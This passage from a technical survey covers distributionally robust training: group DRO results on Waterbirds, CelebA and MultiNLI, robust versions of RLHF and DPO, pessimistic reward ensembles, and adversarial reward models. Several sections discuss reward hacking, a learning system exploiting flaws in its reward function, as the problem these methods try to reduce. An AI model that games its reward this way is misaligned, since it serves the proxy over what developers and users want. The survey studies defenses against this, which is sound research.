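Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that each contain a misleading shortcut. To make one of them, Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

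CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of them show blond men, so a model can easily learn to use gender as a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and the rarest group consists of 1,521 pairs that contain such a word even though the first sentence implies the second.

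Each group is one combination of correct answer and shortcut, which gives four groups for each image dataset and six for MultiNLI. The algorithm requires group labels only during training. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary: average | Group DRO: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
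| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

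When training ran to convergence, group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group in every dataset, but its accuracy on new examples from CelebA's worst group was no better than ordinary training's. A large network can memorize a few dozen or a few thousand rare examples without learning to classify new ones. Memorization drives every group's training loss toward zero, which leaves the model with almost no gradient. The factors exp(η_q × loss) also all approach 1, so the adversary's weights stop moving.

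Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in this setting except on Waterbirds, where group DRO scored 17 points higher on the worst group even though both models fitted the training data perfectly.

The adversary becomes useful again when the network can't fit all its training data. A strong ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, can prevent it from doing so. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty to 1,000 times the default for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds, but a stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI. Early stopping is another way to limit the fit. They trained for one pass through the image data instead of 50 or 300, and for three passes through MultiNLI instead of 20.

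With either restriction, the model has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 97.5%. This explains why regularization alone made ordinary training worse for the rare groups.

Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. For group DRO on Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03, so the adversary shifts weight toward the small one. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%,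 while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative draws examples from every group equally often, with no adversary. After tuning, it reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. On the image datasets, most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from balancing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling was worse than ordinary training.

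The argument against fixed group weights resembles the one against fixed penalties. If the loss is convex, the game's solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights, but finding those weights means solving the game. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a problem with two examples where the game's solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.

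### Weights that change only the route

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the failure extends beyond group DRO. Its theorems cover any method that trains on a weighted average of the examples' losses, even if the weights change during training. The ERM in the title stands for empirical risk minimization, which is ordinary training on the average loss.

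In a model with three parameters trained on two examples, changing the weights on the examples changes how fast each error shrinks but not where training stops. The prediction for one example is w₁ and should be 1. The prediction for the other is w₂ and should be −1. The third parameter, w₃, affects neither, and all three start at zero. With a squared loss and a step size of 1, equal weights on the two examples halve both errors every round. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 cut one error by 90% and the other by 10% every round. Training ends at (1, −1, 0) in both cases.

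The same holds for any linear model with more parameters than examples, if the inputs are linearly independent. Every update is a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the examples. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

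They extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that mild regularization doesn't help. For regression, if regularization still lets the training loss fall below ε, the predictions are within about √ε of those from ordinary training. This fits the earlier experiments, where group DRO worked reliably only once regularization kept the network from fitting the data perfectly.

The theorems assume a linear or extremely wide network and training that continues indefinitely, so they don't rule out gains from early stopping. Zhai and colleagues respond that two large benchmark studies found no significant improvement in real applications even with early stopping. One of those studies is about domain generalization, where the test data come from groups absent from training, and group DRO offers no guarantee for such groups.

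Zhai and colleagues also suggest ways around the problem. Developers can collect more data or start from a better pretrained model, since the starting point affects the result. They can require the classifier to separate small groups by a wider margin. Or they can replace the usual loss with one that decays more slowly for confident correct answers, which lets the weights influence the final classifier.

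### An adversary with too much freedom

Group DRO requires someone to specify the groups. Other versions of DRO let the adversary reweight individual examples, as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the training data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows that in classification, this reweighting can fail to make the classifier more robust.

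Suppose the adversary may multiply any example's weight by up to 5. A classifier that is wrong for 10% of every group has a worst-case error of 50%. Another classifier is wrong for every member of a minority that makes up 8% of the data and right for everyone else, so its worst-case error is 40%. Training against this adversary therefore selects the second classifier, as ordinary training would. The adversary moves weight onto the mistakes, so the worst-case error depends only on how many there are, even when they all fall on one group.

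Hu and colleagues prove that the problem remains even though training uses smooth losses instead of counting mistakes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the game still yields the best classifier for the original training distribution. With limited data, each stationary point of the game is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers.

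Their remedy is to give all examples in a group the same weight, as group DRO does, but the theorems then no longer apply. They compared the approaches in 12 tests with linear models, measuring error under the worst reweighting of the groups. Shared weights beat ordinary training in 11 tests, while the unrestricted adversary beat it in only two. On a census dataset, shared weights lowered worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

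The unrestricted adversary also handles bad data poorly, because it puts more weight on examples with high losses, and mislabeled examples have high losses too. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Two DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated even as their losses fell steadily. Removing the 1,000 hardest of 5,049 training examples made both methods accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable again but barely affected ordinary training.

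*Contextures* (2025), which presents the same evidence, acknowledges the possible objection that hard examples aren't necessarily outliers. The label-flipping test partly addresses this objection, because the flipped labels were certainly wrong.

DORO drops a small share ε of each batch, the examples with the highest losses, before the adversary sets its weights. In one version, the adversary then concentrates on the worst share of the remaining examples (the CVaR measure). On CelebA with 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with CVaR plus DORO. Adding DORO to CVaR also cut the standard deviation of average accuracy across training passes from 11.5 points to 4.0, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

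The filter doesn't distinguish mislabeled examples from correctly labeled examples of rare groups. CelebA's smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so if DORO discards 1% of the data (ε = 1%), it could in principle remove the whole group. The best setting in one test was ε = 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered worst-group accuracy.

Group DRO is less exposed to outliers because its adversary can't single out an example, but a small group with many wrong labels can still attract too much weight. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as highly sensitive early in training to noisy minority examples and to the random starting point. It keeps the group weights equal for the first few passes, until the classifier has stabilized, and then lets the adversary change them.

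### Group DRO in recent comparisons

Group DRO remains a standard baseline when every training example has a group label. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists Group DRO's worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, close to the 2019 results. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, its worst-group accuracy is only 69.0%, although its average accuracy is 89.9%.

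Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is an alternative that takes less compute. It trains a network normally, then retrains only the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for group DRO, and on CelebA of 88.3% for DFR and 88.9% for group DRO. These figures come from earlier papers, not a new head-to-head test. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that retraining the last layer gives no improvement if the new data has the same group proportions as the original training set, so the benefit seems to come from better group balance.

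Waterbirds may no longer be a useful test. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves it out because some of its labels are wrong, its rarest group has only 56 training images, and existing methods already perform about equally well on it.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports a harder independent test. Most of the training sets had 800 images, with eight in each rare group and two more for validation. The Follicles dataset was less extreme, with 93 training images in its smallest group. Delzer and Bender started from networks that had already learned a shortcut and tried to correct them. In the symmetric versions, each class has a rare group, while in the asymmetric versions only one does. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

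| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background (symmetric) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, background (asymmetric) | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, watermark (asymmetric) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond hair, gender (asymmetric) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
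| Cancer, hospital coloring (symmetric) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Cancer, hospital coloring (asymmetric) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles, size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO improved the worst group's accuracy in eight of the nine cases, but often left it near 50% or lower. It also needed several hundred passes through the data, sometimes more than a thousand. CFKD, which did better in six cases, alters images until the network changes its answer, then has an expert check whether the correct answer has changed too. In these experiments, the expert was another network trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images the network had already memorized.

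Delzer and Bender repeated the test with group labels inferred using SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's answer. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On the asymmetric cancer task, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% with true labels to 38.6% with inferred ones, below that of the uncorrected network.

On the symmetric smiling task, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, although only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. Worse labels are unlikely to have caused this improvement. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to model selection, because they chose the final network using only two validation images from each rare group.

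Other methods for inferring groups have done better. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports average worst-group accuracy on five tabular benchmarks. The paper's method reached 72.57% with estimated groups, compared with 71.79% for group DRO with true groups. Using true groups raised that method's accuracy by about one point, to 73.66%.

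Many methods that train without group labels still need them for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to choose the saved version of every model it compared, including those trained without group labels. The DORO experiments did the same, and Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to choose a model without these labels.

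Group DRO has also been applied to large language models. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), it produced lower losses for Llama-3.3-70B than ordinary fine-tuning did. A variant that limits how much extra weight a group can receive had losses 34.4% lower than Group DRO's, on average across groups.

### What a worst-group score guarantees

Worst-group accuracy works as a safety requirement because a minimum for the worst group is a minimum for every group. If accuracy is at least 88% in each group, it is also at least 88% on any mixture of those groups.

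Like other forms of DRO, though, group DRO doesn't take that minimum as an input, so even its best result may fall short of it. If one group is intrinsically difficult, for example because its labels are partly random, the adversary puts its weight on that group even if training can't improve it. The losses of other groups can then rise to the same level without affecting the objective. A developer with a limit for each group could instead give each limit its own Lagrange multiplier.

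The groups don't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. But the lipstick label worked because it is closely related to gender, and the method would not protect against a shortcut unrelated to any named attribute.

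Average performance within a group hides failures, just as it does across a whole population. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* tests this by changing which blond men are in CelebA's test set. It moves 164 without glasses from the test set to the training set and 100 with glasses into the test set, so at least 100 of the 116 blond men in the new test set wear glasses. A model could do well on the original test group and poorly on the new one, even though both are labeled as blond men.

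Small groups also make the score uncertain. CelebA's original test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88.9% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, and the true figure could plausibly be between 84% and 93%. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so a missed cancer counts the same as a false alarm.

Some systems return a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found that setting a separate threshold for each group after training made the worst group's rate depend much less on how the developer had trained the model. A different rule, which adjusts the threshold for shifts in the data, reached 100% in some CelebA tests by returning both "blond" and "not blond" for every image in the worst group.

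## Worst-case preference data and worst-case rewards

Human preference datasets often lack the group labels that group DRO needs, but developers can still train a language model against any distribution shift within a set distance of the data. They can also let the adversary choose the reward function instead of the data.

### Reweighting human comparisons

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, add an adversary to both stages of RLHF. In the first stage, with y⁺ for the response that people preferred and y⁻ for the other, the reward model's objective becomes

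min over r, max over D within ρ of the training data, of E_D[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

Total variation distance measures the shift as the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary may reassign 20% of the data.

Training applies this idea to one small batch of comparisons at a time. Each step computes the loss on every comparison, finds the weights within ρ of equal weighting that maximize the total loss, and updates the reward model with those weights. Under total variation, this moves weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two lowest-loss comparisons drop to zero and the highest-loss comparison rises from 10% of the weight to 30%. With ρ = 1, the highest-loss comparison gets all of the weight.

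In the second stage, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the adversary shifts weight toward the prompts with the lowest reward after the KL penalty. The convergence proof covers natural policy gradient, but the experiments used PPO with reweighted advantages. In both stages, the program solves for new weights in every batch, so the adversary can't lag behind the model as a Lagrange multiplier does.

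Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B-it on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors from five runs.

| ρ | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
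|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 |

The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about the size of its standard error. Reasoning improved more, mostly because accuracy on one of its seven subsets rose from 47.7% to 61.7% in a single run. Above ρ = 0.2, accuracy fell sharply and training became erratic. A standard error of 10.9 over five runs implies that single runs typically differed from their mean by about 24 points.

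RewardBench was probably more than 0.2 from the training data, outside the uncertainty set that worked. Two distributions are within 0.2 of each other only if they overlap by at least 80%, and a benchmark with no prompts from the training data is at a distance of 1. Mandal and colleagues didn't measure RewardBench's distance. Only a radius of 1 is certain to include it, and training with that radius reduced the reward model to guessing. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the improvement in reasoning, and Mandal and colleagues write that the cause is unclear.

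For the language model itself, robust PPO with ρ = 0.1 raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH-Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench, two test sets outside the training data. At larger values of ρ, accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary PPO. A robust version of DPO with ρ = 0.8 improved more, by 1.4 and 2.4 points on the same tests, but it improved by 3.5 points on data like the training set. Protection against shifts should help most on unfamiliar data, so some of this gain probably has another cause.

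### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, also make DPO robust, but against changes in what users prefer. They reject alternating updates between model and adversary as unstable and impractical for large language models. They also have no samples from the shifted distributions the adversary might choose, so both of their methods replace the adversary with a formula.

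The first method, KLDPO, uses KL divergence to limit how far the distribution can shift from the training data. The worst-case distribution then weights each comparison i in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), where ℓᵢ is its loss and τ is a temperature. A lower τ corresponds to a larger uncertainty set. Like the total variation method, KLDPO can only reweight comparisons that are already in the data.

The second, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. The adversary can now alter the examples themselves. If it moves example zᵢ by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by about ∇ℓ(zᵢ)·δᵢ. When the root mean square of the moves can't exceed ρ, the most damaging choice raises the average loss by

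ρ·√(average of ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖²).

WDPO trains on the ordinary DPO loss plus a term that penalizes models whose loss is sensitive to small changes in the data. A theorem supports this approximation of the worst-case loss only if ρ, the allowed distance from the training data, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. That suits errors from limited sampling, which also shrink with more data, better than a lasting difference between annotators and users.

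In a controlled test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on artificial preferences that gave fear a weight of 90% and anger 10%, then raised the weight on anger up to 100%. Ordinary DPO got worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. Both emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the response pairs stay the same and the weights are simply averaged, the KL divergence between the old and new labels is at most about 0.37. But KLDPO fixes τ instead of a radius, and the radius that τ implies changes with the losses during training, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the shift stayed inside the set.

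They also trained Llama models on preferences from ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 objectives. With a 1-billion-parameter model, both methods beat DPO on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. With larger models, KLDPO improved some general test scores. For the 3-billion-parameter model at τ = 0.005, instruction following rose from 0.55 to 0.74 and mathematics from 0.08 to 0.19. For the 8-billion-parameter model at τ = 0.01, instruction following rose from 0.62 to 0.75 and mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

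These gains may not come from robustness. At τ = 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the weight. If the training runs followed the published formula, nearly all the weight went to a few comparisons, and the models may have changed less as a result. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions, but the main results leave out their scores, so it is unclear whether KLDPO improved them or only harmed them less than DPO did.

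Under Xu and colleagues' bounds, halving the error in the model's parameters takes 16 times as much data with robust DPO, but only four times as much with ordinary DPO. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) point out that the proof of these bounds has a gap, because it applies a result for a fixed policy to a policy chosen from the data. They close the gap for their own method and prove that, with Wasserstein and KL sets, it needs only four times as much data to halve the error. Their proof assumes linear rewards, a simple class of policies and data that cover the relevant responses.

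Their method samples two responses and fits the change in the responses' relative probability to the difference in their rewards. The adversary reweights the squared errors of this fit. One version measures shifts by chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared change in relative weight. It was the most stable method they compared on the same emotion test.

### Reweighting parts of an answer

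A long solution to a math problem may fail because of one bad step, and reweighting the whole answer also affects the routine steps around it. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) lets the adversary reweight spans within each answer. The method builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), a form of PPO that rewards individual tokens, the words and word fragments a model writes. It splits an answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens each, at points where the model gave its chosen token a probability below 5%.

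For a chi-squared set of radius ρ, the worst-case loss has a simple form:

average span loss + √ρ × standard deviation of the span losses.

A span whose loss is z standard deviations above average gets 1 + z√ρ times its usual weight. With the radius of 0.1 used in the experiments, a span whose loss is two standard deviations above average gets 1.63 times its usual weight. At that radius, the formula is exact unless some span's loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations below average, which would make its weight negative. The KL version, with a radius of 0.01, would give the same span about 1.3 times its usual weight.

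Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 math examples and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 coding prompts, once per method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | What it tests | RTO | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math closest to the training data | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | New prompt format | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | New language | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
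| MATH-500 | Harder math | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval | Writing functions | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| MBPP | General Python programming | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

On the math and science tests, gains were largest on prompts that were most like the training data or differed only in format, and small on prompts in Spanish. The uncertainty set helps explain this, because the adversary could only reweight spans of the model's own answers to the training prompts. The set therefore did not include shifts to Spanish or to graduate-level science. The coding gains may reflect a weak baseline, since plain supervised training reached 69.4% on MBPP and 40.5% on LiveCodeBench.

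Dividing answers into spans mattered for the chi-squared version, which scored only 18.6% on MATH-500 when it reweighted whole answers. Using spans raised the KL version's score by just 0.2 points. Robust training took 16% to 17% longer than RTO.

### A supervised loss in the adversary's place

An adversary that chooses the reward function addresses reward hacking more directly. Reward functions that fit the human comparisons equally well can give different scores to responses unlike any that people judged, and ordinary training uses only one of these functions.

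Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, make the adversary pay for a poor fit instead of confining it to a fixed set. Let L(r) be the reward model's usual loss on the comparisons, and let π_base be a baseline policy, such as one that gives the preferred responses in the data. The game can be written as

max over π, min over r, of L(r) + η[J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)].

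A larger η lets the adversary accept a worse fit in return for a lower reward. Under mild conditions, the value stays the same if the adversary moves first, and the game then reduces to a single loss in three steps:

1. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_r = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, and its reward minus the KL penalty averages β·log Z, as in the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues.
2. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z. Averaging this over the baseline's responses gives J_r(π_base).
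3. Subtracting J_r(π_base) cancels β·log Z. Apart from a constant, the bracket becomes −β times the average of log π_r over the baseline's responses.

Written in terms of π_r, L(r) is the DPO loss, so training minimizes

DPO loss − ηβ·E_base[log π(y|x)].

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses. It replaces the adversary, so there is no second player to oscillate.

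Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. A model that gives c half the time can therefore minimize the loss for any β. Adding the supervised loss on a moves all the probability to a.

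This protection depends on how good the baseline's responses are. In theory, the trained model is guaranteed to come close to any policy whose responses the data cover well, with an error that halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The guarantee is weak for kinds of responses that people never compared. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, Liu, Lu and colleagues report consistently better results than DPO on two chatbot benchmarks, and a much smaller drop in the probability of the responses people had preferred.

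### Ensembles as worst-case estimates

Developers can also approximate the set of plausible rewards by training several reward models on the same comparisons. They can use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average score so that disagreement counts against a response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules approximate one game. If p is the distribution of scores for a response, the adversary replaces it with another distribution Q and pays β times the KL divergence between them. The resulting reward is

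min over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β falls toward zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is lower than the average by the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact worst-case reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
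|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest model score. Hahami and colleagues point this out but still recommend the rule as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance, though even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five models. They recommend setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty but acknowledge that the two don't have to match. At Safe RLHF's β of 0.1, this default would subtract five times the variance.

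Hahami and colleagues review experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than averaging the scores when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. Members trained on the same data can share a mistake, such as overrating long answers. The correct score is then lower than every member's score, so it falls outside the uncertainty set. Finding such a flaw requires a different adversary, such as a model trained to search for overrated responses.

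Training several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* describes a method that estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model and then optimizes against the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the general form of such methods as the predicted reward minus a weight times an uncertainty score. Its list of open problems includes determining when optimizing a learned reward remains safe.

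### How large the uncertainty set should be

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the set by a single number, the correlation c between the training reward and the true reward, measured on the behavior of a reference policy. The two rewards may differ widely on other behavior.

The worst case has a geometric explanation. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then c times the training reward plus √(1 − c²) times some function U that is uncorrelated with it. The adversary chooses U to be low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference did. If m is the new policy's average training reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' behavior, the worst possible true reward is

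c·m − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − m²).

The reference policy scores zero. Suppose policy A has m = 1 and χ² = 2, while policy B raises the training reward further, with m = 2 and χ² = 13.

| Assumed correlation | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.96 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.20 | A |
| 0.5 | −0.37 | −1.60 | Reference policy |

If the true correlation is 0.8 but the developer assumes 0.95, training picks policy B, which may be worse than the reference. If the developer assumes 0.5, training rejects a policy that is certain to be better. The formula doesn't determine which correlation is right, and the developer can't measure the true correlation without access to the true reward.

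The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set and the policy never does anything the reference policy never does. In five simulated environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalizes drift from the reference. The comparison used the worst reward in the assumed set, so it did not test rewards outside that set. They also propose a smaller set for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This set excludes implausible rewards, and the worst-case weights show which features the policy is most exposed to.

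Another way to avoid a timid policy is to change what the adversary maximizes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has it maximize regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same reward function. Suppose declining a request scores 0 under two plausible reward functions, while answering scores 10 under one and −1 under the other. Declining has the better worst-case reward, 0 compared with −1. But its regret can be as high as 10, while the regret from answering is at most 1, so minimizing worst-case regret favors answering.

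### Adversaries without a formula

For some uncertainty sets, finding the worst case is itself a hard problem for the adversary. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that can depend in complicated ways on how often a policy visits each situation. Lagrangian training is a special case in which the uncertainty set consists of the possible multipliers. If the objective is strongly concave in the adversary's choice, each policy has a single worst case that changes smoothly as the policy changes. Repeated updates by the two players then approach a point where neither can improve by taking another gradient step.

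Without concavity, the adversary may find a different local maximum each time, and the worst case can jump after a small change in the policy, so training may cycle. One example is an agent that explores using measured features of its surroundings, when those features may change after release. The proposed remedy penalizes both players for moving far from their last positions and has each take a trial step before the real one, much like the optimistic method of Li and colleagues. The proof still assumes that there is at least one solution that the combined updates never point away from.

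The simpler, concave method was tested on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, using 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. The test checked whether the objective converged, but not whether the model still met its limit when the objective changed.

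## Reward models trained against an adversary

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed using an adversary to find flaws in a reward function. They noted that a learning system can keep trying new ways to exploit its reward function, which is static and can't respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the system counts as high reward but that people label as low. This agent, they added, would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". They left the idea as a proposal.

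### A learned cost for imitation

In the same year, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a policy and a cost function against each other. Their policy has no reward to learn from, only recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state s and an action a and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the policy and not from the expert. The game is

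min over π, max over D, of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − c·H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and c is a small weight. For the policy, log D acts as a cost.

If the policy reaches a state-action pair twice as often as the expert does, the best discriminator outputs 2/3, for a cost of −0.41. If the policy reaches the pair half as often as the expert, the output is 1/3 and the cost is −1.10. The policy therefore lowers its total cost by more often reaching the pairs it reaches too rarely. Once it matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and every action has the same cost.

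This game is related to Lagrangian training. Ho and Ermon start from a constrained problem in which the policy must visit every combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. Each constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the cost of that combination. A few recordings of the expert cover only a tiny part of a large task, so Ho and Ermon relax the exact match and let a network supply the costs.

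Training alternates one gradient step for the discriminator with one TRPO step for the policy, using TRPO to keep noisy estimates from changing the policy too much. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. With a simulated humanoid, the policy matched the expert, while supervised imitation never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Supervised imitation needed less expert data on one task, a reaching arm. The game also used about as much simulator time as training the expert from the true reward.

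### Two reward models and an attacker

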